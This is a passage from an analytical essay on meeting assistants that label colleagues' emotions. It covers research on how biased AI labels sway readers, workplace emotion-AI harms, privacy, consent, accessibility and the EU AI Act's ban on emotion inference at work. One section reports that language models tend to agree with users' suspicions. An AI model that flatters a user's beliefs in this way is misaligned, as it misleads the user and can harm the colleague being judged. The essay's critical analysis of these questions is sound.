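The effect is probably weaker in an office than in this experiment. People may reasonably expect a machine to beat them at averaging 12 faces in half a second, and nobody in the experiment knew the person in the photographs. Dana knows Priya and may trust her own impression more. The drift also took time to develop, since participants still answered "more sad" only 50.7% of the time in the first block. One summary would be unlikely to change how Dana sees people in general, though a manager who reads such labels every day might be more at risk. Glickman and Sharot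 did not test whether the bias lasts after people stop using the program.

Their results also partly support the other side. In an experiment in which 120 people estimated the direction of moving dots, an accurate program reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Believing a label therefore does harm only when the label is wrong, or when the person had reason to keep the feeling private. But people are poor judges of which programs are influencing them. The participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, although the biased one had affected them just as much.

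Glickman and Sharot also found out when a program exaggerates bias. They trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, and its own bias stayed at 3%. When they added the same bias to random answers, the program called every set "more sad". Labels for real emotions fall between these two cases, because strangers' ratings are inconsistent but not random. The program was far simpler than a language model, so the result gives developers a reason to check their systems for the same problem but doesn't show that those systems have it.

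Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022), in *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, came closer to meeting conditions by showing students one person at a time. The students watched a 30-second video and rated the person's emotions, facial expressions, and words and actions. Then they watched it again beside an AI system's emotion score, which the researchers had adjusted to be too positive or too negative.

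In one experiment, 44 students watched a video of a politician attacking an opponent. Those who saw very negative scores ended up with a worse impression of her than those who saw neutral scores, although neither group's ratings had changed significantly from its earlier ones. In another, 36 students saw a cheerful runner. Neutral scores made him seem significantly less positive, but very positive scores made no significant difference. In the last experiment, 17 students saw very positive scores beside a job interviewer with a neutral expression, and their impressions of the interviewer improved.

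This evidence is weak because the groups were small, the last experiment had no comparison group, and students who rated the same video twice may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The statistics also appear to treat several ratings by one student as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. But the experiments address how a label changes one person's view of another. Ratings of the person's words and actions tended to change with the ratings of emotion. If that happens with meeting summaries, a reader who learns that Priya was resentful may also take her objections to the schedule less seriously.

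Telling readers about a system's weaknesses may not protect them from its errors. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, Rhue (2023) gave people labelling facial expressions both an emotion program's scores and measures of how fair those scores were. They could still rely on the scores and repeat the program's inconsistencies. The scores had less influence when the emotion was easy to recognize. Readers would therefore rely on an assistant most in ambiguous cases like Priya's, where it has the least evidence.

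People who attended the meeting formed their own impression before reading the AI's label, an advantage over those who missed it and have only the label. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matching faces did much worse when an AI system gave them wrong answers, and it cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this overreliance. However, Glickman and Sharot's participants also decided first and still deferred to the AI a third of the time.

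### Acting on it

The effect of a label depends a great deal on who reads it and when. It might make people kinder. For example, Dana could read that Priya was frustrated and ask her what was wrong. An employer that judges people by their work might ignore the label altogether.

Suppose an assistant writes in its summary that "Priya agreed to the 14th but was resentful", and the software emails the summary to everyone on the invitation. Someone who missed the meeting forwards it to the head of the department. In the spring, Dana has to write Priya's appraisal and asks the assistant how Priya contributed to meetings over the year. It finds three similar labels and drafts a sentence saying that Priya "struggles to accept decisions", which turns three guesses about her feelings into a claim about her character. If Priya later faces discipline, her employer could cite the labels as a pattern.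 If she sues, either side's lawyers might ask for the meeting records.

These harms are plausible because they require only ordinary office software and habits. But none of the studies of workers described here reports an emotion label from a meeting summary leading to a bad appraisal, a dismissal or a lawsuit. The documented cases involve software that employers bought to monitor emotions.

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes several of the harms to people who are labelled. It draws on interviews conducted in 2021 with 15 workers in the United States, six of whom knew that their employer used software to infer how they felt.

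| What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| A performance review drew on video-based emotion tracking and other data to suggest that an employee was dissatisfied. Managers began to doubt that the employee was up to the job. | A colleague at the same call centre |
| A school employer used emotion scores to coach teachers on how to express themselves, and warned that they might not be rehired. | One of the teachers |
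| An employer raised a healthcare worker's negative emotions and her lack of warmth towards patients. She felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant, and eventually left. | A colleague |

These consequences are serious, but the evidence for them is the workers' own accounts, and two of the three are second-hand. The accounts show that some employers act on inferred emotions when they have access to them. Employers are less likely to use a meeting summary in an appraisal, because nobody designed it for that, though the spring appraisal shows how it could happen.

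One manager in the interviews recalled that her organization had dismissed a woman without cause. She thought emotion data could be useful in such a situation by giving the employer "concrete data" to "build a case". An employer in that position would be looking to support a decision it had already made, so a vague or inaccurate label might serve as well as a correct one.

### Correcting it

If a summary gives the wrong launch date, anyone can check the recording and fix it. A sceptic could say that an emotion label is no different, because Priya can ask Dana to change it, the software may let her edit the page, and European data protection law gives people some rights over records about them.

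Priya can't use any of these remedies unless she knows the label exists, and she may not know if it appeared in Dana's private chat. She then has to show that it is wrong. The recording can't settle this, because it contains only the words and behaviour that the assistant has already interpreted. Her own account is the best evidence available, but readers may discount it because she has an obvious interest in denying that she resents her manager. They might even take an irritated denial as confirmation of the label.

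To correct the label convincingly, Priya may also have to explain why her voice was flat. She may not mind mentioning a headache. If the reason was a miscarriage, a divorce or a job interview elsewhere, she has to choose between leaving the wrong label in place and revealing something private. The pregnant healthcare worker faced this choice when she had to explain her mood to her employer.

Correcting a summary may not correct every copy of it. Priya can get the summary changed, but the forwarded email, the weekly digest and the draft appraisal will still contain the old version unless someone finds and corrects them. Adding her own account beside the label would at least let later readers see that she disputes it, but she would have none of this work if the assistant had left the label out.

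### Performing for the software

Workers who know that software is assessing their emotions may suffer before anyone reads a label. Many jobs already require emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for producing or suppressing feelings to show the ones the job demands. A flight attendant does this when smiling at a rude passenger. Roemmich and colleagues found that monitoring adds to this work because employees also have to manage how they look to the software.

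One customer service worker, a Black woman, described getting an automatic prompt during calls to smile more. She had to stay upbeat with openly racist customers, knowing that the software was checking. A teacher controlled her face and lowered her voice so that the system would not pick up stress or her disagreement with a lesson plan. She felt that she was not allowed even to be angry at work, since a bad day could lead to an investigation.

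The teacher's behaviour shows why emotional labour is more than obedience. Roemmich and colleagues argue that it also protects people's privacy, because a calm face keeps an employer from knowing what they feel. Software that supposedly detects hidden feelings threatens that protection, and people may respond by hiding more.

Meetings would suffer if people reacted to assistants in the same way. Marcus might not say that he is worried about testing time if he expects the summary to call him anxious. At the call centre, workers complained about the emotion tracking only in person, where the company could not record them. People react to what they believe the software does, so an assistant that never infers emotions could still have this effect if nobody has told the staff that it doesn't.

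### What workers expect

Surveys show that many people share these worries. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 US adults about software that infers employees' emotions. Of these, 50.9% raised the loss of privacy, 33.4% feared unfair decisions such as being fired or missing a promotion, and about 32% saw no benefit to themselves. But 30.6% thought the software could help employers notice and support people with health problems, and 15.4% thought it could help manage workloads and performance.

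Before answering, participants rated scenarios that mostly described helpful purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. This may have made their answers more favourable, although Corvite and colleagues note that the scenarios could also have provoked a negative reaction.

Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, analysed ratings of emotion-inference scenarios from one sample of 300 adults and another of 385 people from minority groups. Participants generally judged the scenarios unfavourably, even though the scenarios assumed that people had consented and that their data would stay confidential. They were more positive about using the inferences for workplace safety or for mental health support for whole groups than for diagnosing individuals.

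*Feeling unheard* (2025), a news report from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a more recent survey of nearly 600 people that found low comfort with emotion-detecting AI in all 11 settings it covered, including work. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise. People of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion-detecting AI than white people were, though not with its use in job interviews.

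These studies are good evidence of what people object to. Such evidence is part of what an argument about privacy needs, because privacy depends on which uses of information people consider acceptable. The interviews can also reveal harms that a researcher might not have thought of, such as having to disclose a pregnancy to explain a mood.

The studies can't show how often such harms happen. Nine of the 15 interviewees had no known experience of the software and were responding to imagined versions of it, and the survey participants were also making predictions. People sometimes get used to technology they disliked in advance, or discover problems they had not expected. Nazanin Andalibi worked on all four studies, and two of them use the same survey, so they are not four independent confirmations. The studies were also about monitoring by employers, and people might feel differently about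 one sentence in a summary or a label that only a colleague sees.

### When the label is right

The privacy argument is that the assistant can wrong Priya by labelling her resentful, even if the label is accurate and Dana treats her better as a result.

People at work constantly decide which feelings to share. Priya accepted the date without saying how she felt. She may want to protect her relationship with Dana, wait for a better moment to raise the problem, or cool off and forget about it. She may also think her feelings are none of her employer's business. An accurate label takes this decision away from her. Roemmich and colleagues call the control she loses "emotional privacy."

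On this view, better technology makes the problem worse. Priya can plausibly deny a label that is right a quarter of the time, but not one that is nearly always right. Corvite and colleagues likewise suggest that some harms would remain even if developers solved the problems of accuracy and bias. The pregnant healthcare worker may be an example. Her colleague's account suggests that she really was experiencing negative emotions, so the employer may have read her mood correctly. The reading still meant she could no longer keep a secret, and it contributed to her losing her job.

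The argument applies to pleasant feelings too. One teacher told Roemmich and colleagues that software might show she was really happy at work, but she didn't see why anybody needed to know that either. An employer that knows how much someone loves a job might, for example, feel less need to offer a raise.

People read each other's feelings all the time, and Dana does not wrong Priya by noticing that she is upset. This suggests that the wrong lies mostly in what happens afterwards. Dana can't help forming an impression, but she can choose whether to write it down or pass it on. An assistant that reports every feeling it detects will often report what a tactful colleague would keep to herself. A social worker in the interviews made a similar distinction. She did not mind her employer asking how she felt, because she could choose whether to answer, but she objected to software inferring it from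 how she wrote or how her body reacted.

Safety can also outweigh privacy. A production supervisor in the interviews, who worked around dangerous machinery, accepted that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, although she worried that the software would misread her face. Decisions about a launch date rarely involve comparable danger.

### Consent from people who need the job

Asking for Priya's consent before the assistant describes her feelings would seem to solve the privacy problem, as long as she can refuse without serious consequences.

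Of the six people with known experience of the software, only the call-centre worker said that the employer had asked for consent. He said that workers had to sign to keep their jobs, and that a co-worker who did not sign willingly had to leave. One of Corvite and colleagues' participants called consent in this setting "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control.

A meeting assistant puts less pressure on people, but refusing is still difficult. Priya could object when the recording starts, but she would have to explain why in front of Dana and everyone else. She could leave, but she would miss any decision that affects her work. Most people in her position would probably say nothing, and their silence shows very little about what they want. Even someone who is happy to have a meeting recorded for the minutes has not agreed to have their feelings described.

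The less a demand has to do with the work, the less an employer can justify it by pointing out that the employee gave in. Employees also accept their hours and pay under unequal power, but we don't usually treat those agreements as worthless, because hours and pay are part of the exchange that makes up a job. A teacher in the interviews argued that feelings are not part of that exchange, saying "you don't pay me to have conversations about how I'm feeling".

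Consent works better when the person can say no privately, change their mind and lose nothing by it. A tick box in an employment contract would not meet that standard, but an assistant would if it described Priya's emotions only when she asked.

### Feelings that everyone in the meeting saw

A final reply is that Priya had nothing left to protect, because she spoke and turned off her camera in front of two colleagues. If her resentment was obvious, the assistant only wrote down what they already knew.

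This assumes that Priya's colleagues saw resentment, when they only heard seven words and saw a dark screen. Marcus may have taken the remark for a joke and Dana for a complaint. Each can keep their own interpretation, doubt it, or ask Priya. The label replaces these interpretations with a single written one that looks like part of the minutes.

Passing on someone's feelings can violate their privacy even when those feelings were obvious to everyone present. If Priya had burst into tears, Dana and Marcus would have known she was distressed, but that would not make the information free to share with everyone else. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, a doctor who tells a patient's employer about her drinking problem breaks the norms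 under which she disclosed it.

People in a meeting expect their colleagues to see their faces and hear their voices. They generally don't expect the head of the department to read about their tears the next morning, or a new manager to find a record of them in a search two years later. Roemmich and Andalibi argue that Nissenbaum's theory should also take into account what people use the information for. Colleagues who see Priya cry can comfort her or postpone the discussion, while someone who reads about it when preparing her appraisal would be using it to judge her.

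The reply is therefore strongest when Dana asks the assistant privately about something she plainly saw in the meeting. Then the audience barely changes, and the main risks are that the answer is wrong or that Dana passes it on. The reply is much weaker for a summary that goes to people who were not in the meeting.

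## The case for reporting emotion

People who missed a meeting have the most to gain from knowing how the participants felt. Dana and Marcus heard Priya's tone, but the head of the department has only the summary. If it leaves out every feeling, it can mislead her even when every sentence is true.

### What absent colleagues need to know

The argument for emotion labels is that they give absent colleagues the early warning of resentment or conflict that they need and that a list of decisions doesn't provide. Suppose someone who missed a meeting reads "The team agreed to the 14th" and promises that date to a customer. If she learns two weeks later that Priya gave in unwillingly and that Marcus never thought there was time for testing, she could fairly say that the summary left out something she needed to know.

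Managers need such warnings, and a bare list of decisions leaves them out. Samrose, McDuff and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 employees of a large technology company before building *MeetingCoach*, a dashboard that analyses video meetings. Of these, 78% thought it very important to understand social signals in meetings. But employees who objected to including sentiment in the dashboard doubted that AI could measure it, found it intrusive, didn't know what they would do with it, or thought a meeting could have a negative tone without being bad. People who later tried the dashboard thought the transcript and the list of questions would help someone who had missed the meeting, but that sentiment might be useful only when it turned sharply negative.

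A label may not give the right warning. The department head needs to know that there is a problem and what it is about. If she reads "Priya was resentful," she learns only that there may be one. If she reads "Priya agreed, saying that the team was again doing it Dana's way, and Marcus raised a concern about testing time," she learns both and can phone Marcus before she promises anything. When people state their objections, reporting their words works better than a label.

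Reporting only words and behaviour works less well when people don't say how they feel. Priya might have said only "Fine", in a voice that made everyone else stop talking. An assistant with the recording could report that nobody spoke for ten seconds, but someone who missed the meeting might not see why the silence mattered. Some conflicts also form over months, as someone who used to argue stops arguing, and no single quotation shows the change. An assistant that reports only words and behaviour would miss some of these cases, which is a real loss. An emotion detector might catch them, but about three in four of the labels in the earlier example were false, and a manager who followed up every one would soon stop paying attention to them.

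A meeting summary can document bullying without labeling anyone's emotions, even though bullying may seem the strongest case for such labels. If Dana interrupts Marcus five times and mocks his estimate, an investigator needs a record of the interruptions and the mocking words. Adding "Marcus felt intimidated" introduces a guess that Dana can dispute, unless Marcus says so himself.

### If a human note-taker would write it

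People wrote "Priya wasn't happy about this" in notes and emails long before meeting assistants existed. If people guess emotions no better than software does, it seems inconsistent to accept that sentence from a colleague but object to it from an assistant.

The claim about accuracy is at least partly right. Park, Tang and Chevalier (2026) report in *FaceValue* that software for reading facial expressions can match or beat untrained people on constrained benchmarks, but that this advantage may not carry over to natural settings. The experiment with students arguing about films showed that people also do poorly with transcripts. A stranger taking notes might well do no better than a good model. Marcus has an advantage over both because he knows Priya and heard her speak.

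But two equally accurate guesses can do different amounts of harm. Marcus might write such a remark once a month, while the detector in the earlier example issued 260 labels a year for a team of ten. If Priya doubts a remark, she can ask Marcus what he meant, but the assistant can only produce an explanation from the same transcript. Glickman and Sharot's participants also gave an answer more weight when they thought it came from AI.

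The comparison doesn't fully excuse Marcus either. Many people would think he had overstepped if he wrote in the formal minutes that Priya was resentful. They would probably accept an email saying "I thought Priya sounded annoyed", because it describes his own impression and has his name on it. Meeting software could let participants add signed comments like this to a summary, so absent readers would get a human impression without the assistant inferring anything. This wouldn't help when nobody comments, or when a junior employee is afraid to sign a remark about a manager's temper.

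### A second opinion in private

Dana may just want to know whether she upset Priya, without recording anything. She might ask a friend the same question. The argument for answering her is that, as an adult, she may think what she likes about her colleagues and take advice about them, and that a private answer harms nobody.

Dana is entitled to ask, and an assistant that refused to discuss the remark at all would be patronizing. Her curiosity may also lead her to treat Priya more kindly. The claim that nobody is harmed is weaker, because a private answer can still spread or influence an appraisal.

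The assistant's answer is also doubtful as a second opinion, because it draws only on a transcript of words Dana already heard and on her question, which may reveal what she suspects. A friend who had been at the meeting would have noticed things she missed.

Language models can simply agree with such suspicions. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some described pasting in confusing messages to find out what the sender meant. Others warned that ChatGPT tends to accept whatever the user suggests. These warnings mostly concerned self-diagnosis, and the posts date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about how a current assistant would answer Dana.

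Even a moderate tendency to agree would make the answer nearly worthless, however. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that Priya is resentful, and asks, "Was Priya being passive-aggressive?" Suppose also that the assistant would say yes 80% of the time if Priya were resentful and 70% of the time if she weren't. By Bayes' rule, a yes should then raise Dana's estimate to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 53%

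Dana would probably come away feeling much surer than that.

An assistant can help Dana more by listing several ways to read the remark and what would support each, and by suggesting that she ask Priya. Dana may not have thought of the headache or the trouble with the last launch. The assistant still gives her a second opinion, but it doesn't pretend to know which reading is right.

Suggesting that Dana ask Priya is less helpful if Priya works for a customer, has left the company or is Dana's boss. Dana might also have to decide tonight whether to apologize, and a list of six possible readings won't help her decide. In that case, "she may well have been annoyed, and an apology would take little effort" is better advice than a quotation or a list. If the guess is wrong, Dana has apologized unnecessarily. The same guess could do far more harm to Priya if Dana used it in an appraisal.

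### People who find social cues hard to read

Reporting emotion could help users who miss some of the emotional cues in meetings. Many autistic people find tone and non-literal language hard to interpret, blind people can't see a colleague's face, and deaf people reading captions can't hear tone of voice. Their colleagues use this information all the time, so if software can supply it, withholding it leaves these users at a disadvantage. This argument is harder to answer than the others because it concerns equal access to work, but it depends on whether automated readings help.

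Some evidence suggests that autistic people want AI to infer emotions for them. In *TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024), eight autistic adults tried a texting app in which GPT-4 explained the tone and meaning of incoming messages, including sarcasm and emojis. On average, they rated their wish to keep using this feature at 6.25 out of 7. Several thought it would help most where they couldn't easily ask the sender, such as in a group chat. Participants also judged the explanations correct, but the messages came from a simulated friend who had no feelings to check them against. The study therefore couldn't show whether the app would be right about a real colleague.

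Always telling these users to ask the colleague can be poor advice, because it sends them back to the conversations they find hardest. Three of Haroon and Dogar's participants said they preferred to ask when a message was unclear, but another, who wondered whether Ben was being passive-aggressive, worried that confronting him might only complicate things. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people preferred language models to human colleagues for help with communication at work, because the models were more available, neutral and private.

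It could do much more than that without labelling Priya. It could explain that "Fine" followed by "your way" often signals reluctant agreement in English, that "Again" suggests the speaker is thinking of an earlier occasion, and that friends also use such phrases as a joke. These facts about the language cover much of what TwIPS did for its users, and they better prepare the user for similar remarks.

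Several possible readings can be harder to handle than one. A participant in the TwIPS study said that seeing every ambiguous phrase in a message underlined would be "anxiety inducing". Someone who needs to know during a live meeting whether to stop talking may be better off with the single most likely reading of a colleague's emotion, and a plain warning that it could be wrong, than with several readings.

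Some autistic people would rather have colleagues describe their own feelings than have software infer them. In *An Emotion Translator*, Zolyomi and Snyder (2024) worked with seven autistic adults, each paired with someone they trusted, to design a chat app that would translate emotions between people. The autistic participants were wary of claims that technology can understand emotions. They liked expressing feelings through a personal set of pictures, which is a form of self-report. Zolyomi and Snyder conclude that users should control how and when they use such features.

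One compromise, from Haroon and Dogar's study, is to show the sender the app's interpretation and let them correct it. Priya would then at least know that the assistant had called her annoyed, and could change it to "joking". But she would also have to confirm or deny a feeling she had chosen not to mention.

Inferring colleagues' emotions may not address autistic workers' biggest problem. For *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 family caregivers and employment-support professionals about autistic workers and workers with intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). They found that employers typically made expectations explicit only after a worker had acted on a guess. "Dana expects the test plan by Friday" may help such a worker more than "Dana was impatient". Curry and colleagues also warn that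 tools that make a workplace easier to understand can expose the worker to surveillance. An assistant that infers colleagues' emotions for an autistic worker can also infer that worker's emotions for colleagues, probably less accurately. The interviewees were not the workers themselves, who might have different priorities.

For blind and deaf users, equal access starts with what other people see and hear. A sighted colleague sees Priya frown and turn her camera off, and has to work out what that means. An assistant that tells a blind user "Priya frowned, then turned her camera off" gives that user the same evidence and the same chance to doubt it. Captions could tell a deaf user that someone spoke "quickly, in a flat voice". These descriptions still lose something that a human companion might supply by whispering "she looks cross". People take in a face or a tone all at once, and no list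 of movements fully replaces hearing that somebody is being sarcastic.

Software that detects emotion can serve disabled people in other ways. In *Inclusive Emotion Technologies* (2024), deaf and hard-of-hearing learners watched a 15-minute video while software read their facial expressions. The learners then reported their emotions at moments they chose. This differs from telling a deaf employee what a colleague feels, because the software read the learners' own faces.

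### Emotional feedback for whole groups

A team leader might want to know how the team is doing without singling anyone out. The argument for group feedback is that teams work better when they notice their members' reactions, that software can detect those reactions, and that a result for the whole group doesn't expose any individual. Researchers have built several systems that test parts of this argument.

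To develop the MeetingCoach dashboard, Samrose and colleagues recorded 28 meetings of eight teams. They accepted a team only if every member agreed, though they point out that people can feel pressured to go along with their colleagues. Software classified the participants' facial expressions and combined them into a sentiment score. The 23 people who rated the dashboard expected it to improve their awareness of what happens in meetings (5.45 out of 7), and were less convinced that it would make meetings more effective (4.45). Each person used it only once, so these ratings are predictions. They rated the sentiment features lower, partly because most meetings were neutral throughout. One person pointed out that people might be serious, which the software could classify as negative.

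*AffectiveSpotlight* (Murali, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment with 117 people. Fourteen of them gave three short talks each, to audiences of about seven. In one talk, a program analysed the audience's faces and head movements, and every 15 seconds it showed the presenter the person who was reacting most. In the other two, presenters saw either randomly chosen people or the ordinary Microsoft Teams screen. Presenters found it easier to see reactions with the program (5.87 out of 7) than with random faces (4.71) or the ordinary screen (5.00), and their opinions of their own talks came closer to the audience's. But neither presenters nor audiences rated the talks as significantly better.

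The program also gave presenters a skewed view, showing them only 40% of the audience, while random selection showed 87%. One listener complained that the presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny. The audience members had volunteered for the study, but the researchers did not tell them how the program worked, so that they would react naturally. Murali and colleagues recommend that in real use, the audience know about the program and accept it beforehand.

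Later systems have mostly shown people their own behaviour. In *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings*, Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues (2025) gave 18 workers a display of their own smiles, nods, gaze and posture. The researchers avoided broader states such as engagement because these are harder to detect accurately and harder for users to act on. Park and colleagues drew comic-style hints over 13 workers' own video to suggest how others might interpret their faces. Participants in both studies felt more aware of the signals they were sending, but this evidence is self-reported.

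*tAIfa* (Almutairi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that gives feedback to teams working in Slack, a workplace chat program. In an experiment with 54 people in 18 teams, the teams that received feedback had longer conversations and took turns more often. Sentiment was only one of seven measures used to produce the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether including it made a difference.

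| System | What it showed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Samrose and colleagues | Each person's facial sentiment, and the team's | The person concerned; the whole team saw the team's |
| Murali and colleagues | The live face of an expressive listener, with no label | The presenter |
| Chow and colleagues | The user's own smiles, nods, gaze and posture | The user |
| Park and colleagues | How others might interpret the user's own face | The user |
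| Almutairi and colleagues | Comments on each person's messages and on the team's | The person concerned; the whole team saw the team's |

None of these systems gave a participant an emotion label for a named colleague. Murali and colleagues deliberately left labels out so that presenters could interpret the faces themselves. The benefits these studies found are therefore not evidence for labelling Priya's emotions, although none of the studies found that labels did worse than the alternatives.

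Group results can also expose individuals. The smallest team in the MeetingCoach study had three members, like Dana's. If Dana knows her own score, she can tell when a low team score comes from Marcus or Priya. A display can change what people are willing to say. *Empathosphere* (Khadpe, Kulkarni and Kaufman, 2021) describes an earlier system that showed how much a group agreed, and some members expressed agreement they did not feel to improve the display. Marcus might similarly keep quiet about testing time to avoid lowering the team's mood score.

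Teams can learn about their members' feelings by asking them. Khadpe and colleagues tested this with 110 online workers in 24 teams. Some teams paused to think about how their teammates were feeling, and learned how perceptive they had been. The other teams reflected on their experience of working together. Members of the teams that considered one another's feelings were more satisfied with their solutions and about 25% more likely to be willing to give teammates feedback. However, the teams were temporary, and people may answer more freely when they won't have to keep working together.

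*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that privately asked people for feedback after each meeting and passed their comments on anonymously, only if they approved. In a laboratory study with 28 people, speaking time became more balanced and meetings improved. At a small consulting firm, the ten participants mostly used the agent to reflect on their own behaviour. They couldn't judge how credible an anonymous comment was, and they were reluctant to disrupt the hierarchy in their teams. Asking for feedback can therefore fail in the workplaces where a manager most needs to hear bad news. Emotion detection might reveal some of what people there won't say, but it would override their decision to keep quiet.

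The case for group feedback is much stronger for a large audience. A presenter on a call with 400 people can't ask each of them how it is going, and Murali and colleagues note that requests for feedback can distract the presenter and the audience. A summary could report that many people looked confused during the pricing section without identifying anyone. Averaging over hundreds of people would also cancel out many individual differences, as it did in the experiment with 2,185 evocative videos.

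Combining readings from several people would not cancel out an error that applies to all of them. For example, Murali and colleagues' program treated furrowed brows as a sign of confusion, but people also furrow their brows when they concentrate. Still, a presenter who sees a message that the audience seems confused can stop and ask whether anyone is lost. If the software was wrong, the meeting loses about ten seconds.

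## What European law forbids and permits

The EU's AI Act has prohibited most emotion inference at work since 2 February 2025. A company in the European Union that used a dashboard like MeetingCoach, which scores a team's mood from the faces on a video call, would probably break the law. The ban probably doesn't apply if an assistant describes Priya as resentful based only on her words. Other laws still apply in that case, and they give her some say over what her employer keeps about her.

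### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that they added prohibitions on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material but left the emotion ban unchanged.

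The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved the text in February 2025, but formal adoption had to wait for translations, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported. All the official language versions have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a University of Trento summary of the July version, gives the same reasons for the emotion ban and the same narrow exception as the February text. The summary omits the February text's examples about smiles, video calls and written text, so a company relying on one of them should check the July wording. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of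 the EU can settle what the Act means.

A vendor breaks the ban by putting a prohibited system on the EU market, and an employer breaks it by using one. The Act also covers companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output, so the ban applies to a Boston firm if colleagues in Lyon read its meeting summaries. Purely personal use is exempt, but Dana's question about a work meeting would not qualify.

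The European Commission's broad interpretation of "workplace" includes virtual spaces and protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Customers do not have this protection, so a call centre may analyse a caller's voice for anger but not the voice of the employee who answers. The Act treats systems that analyse callers in this way as high-risk, which brings extra duties.

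Recital 18 in the Act's preamble lists eleven emotions, including anger, contempt and embarrassment. The list omits frustration and resentment, but it is only illustrative, and the guidelines call for a broad reading. A vendor can't avoid the rule by saying that its software detects an "angry attitude" rather than anger. Pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so an assistant that infers from Marcus's voice that he is tired would not break this rule.

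It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions them, but the ban itself, Article 5(1)(f), does not. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of software that predicts from people's faces on video calls that they intend to resign. The think tank suspects that the ban does not cover intentions, while the Dutch data protection authority interprets it as including them. The same uncertainty would apply to the claim that Priya turned her camera off "to make a point" if the assistant based it on video.

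Recital 18 also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. In the guidelines' example, a system that observes a smile is not doing emotion recognition unless it concludes that the person is happy. The same applies to a frown, a raised voice or a whisper. The law therefore separates observable behaviour from attributed emotion much as Barrett and colleagues did, and Recital 44 gives similar scientific reasons. It adds that employers have power over workers, who could be treated unfavourably as a result.

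Authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (BioDiritto). They have had this power since 2 August 2025 (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025).

### Whether the ban reaches words

Two definitions elsewhere in the Act limit Article 5(1)(f) to biometric data, which the provision itself does not mention. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face.

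The European Commission argues that the ban should have the same scope as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which cover only systems that use biometric data. Recital 44 supports this reading, because it describes the danger of inferring emotions from biometric data and then says lawmakers should "therefore" prohibit such systems at work.

A worker's lawyer could reply that lawmakers chose not to use an available defined term. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions, without specifying what data they use. An employer also has the same power over Priya whether the assistant analyzes her face or her words. The Commission's interpretation is probably better, since the recital explains what worried lawmakers, but it is not binding, and vendors of text-only software are relying on it.

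The definition of biometric data could also be narrower than the Commission thinks. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Commission says this requirement does not apply to the AI Act's ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under Recital 14 of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, software that measures a smile but cannot identify the person might fall outside the ban.

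### Four designs for the same assistant

Under the Commission's interpretation, the sentence "Priya was resentful" can be legal or illegal depending on what information the assistant uses. The table applies that interpretation to four designs.

| Design | What the language model receives | Reporting a sigh or a frown | Calling Priya resentful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Words and speakers' names | Not possible unless someone mentions it | Probably outside the ban |
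| Tagged transcript | Words and tags such as [sighs] | Permitted | Probably banned if the model uses the tag |
| Audio | Words and voices | Permitted for the sigh | Banned if the model uses her voice |
| Video | Words, voices and faces | Permitted | Banned if the model uses her voice or face |

The text-only design depends on an example in the European Commission's guidelines, which place software that infers emotions from written text to determine an article's tone outside the ban. A transcript differs somewhat from an article because software produces it by processing people's voices. But the guidelines include inferring emotions from the way someone types in the ban, so the distinction seems to be between what people express and how their bodies produce it. Priya's seven words are on the permitted side, even if the software used a voiceprint to work out that she said them, because the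 voiceprint shows who spoke, not what she felt.

Some transcripts also record when each word began. A language model could use those timings to infer reluctance from a four-second pause before "Fine", which is very similar to inferring emotion from keystrokes. A speech recognizer may also have added the full stops in Priya's answer because she paused. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a company over punctuation, but a vendor that wants to stay clearly outside the ban should remove the timings before the model interprets the transcript.

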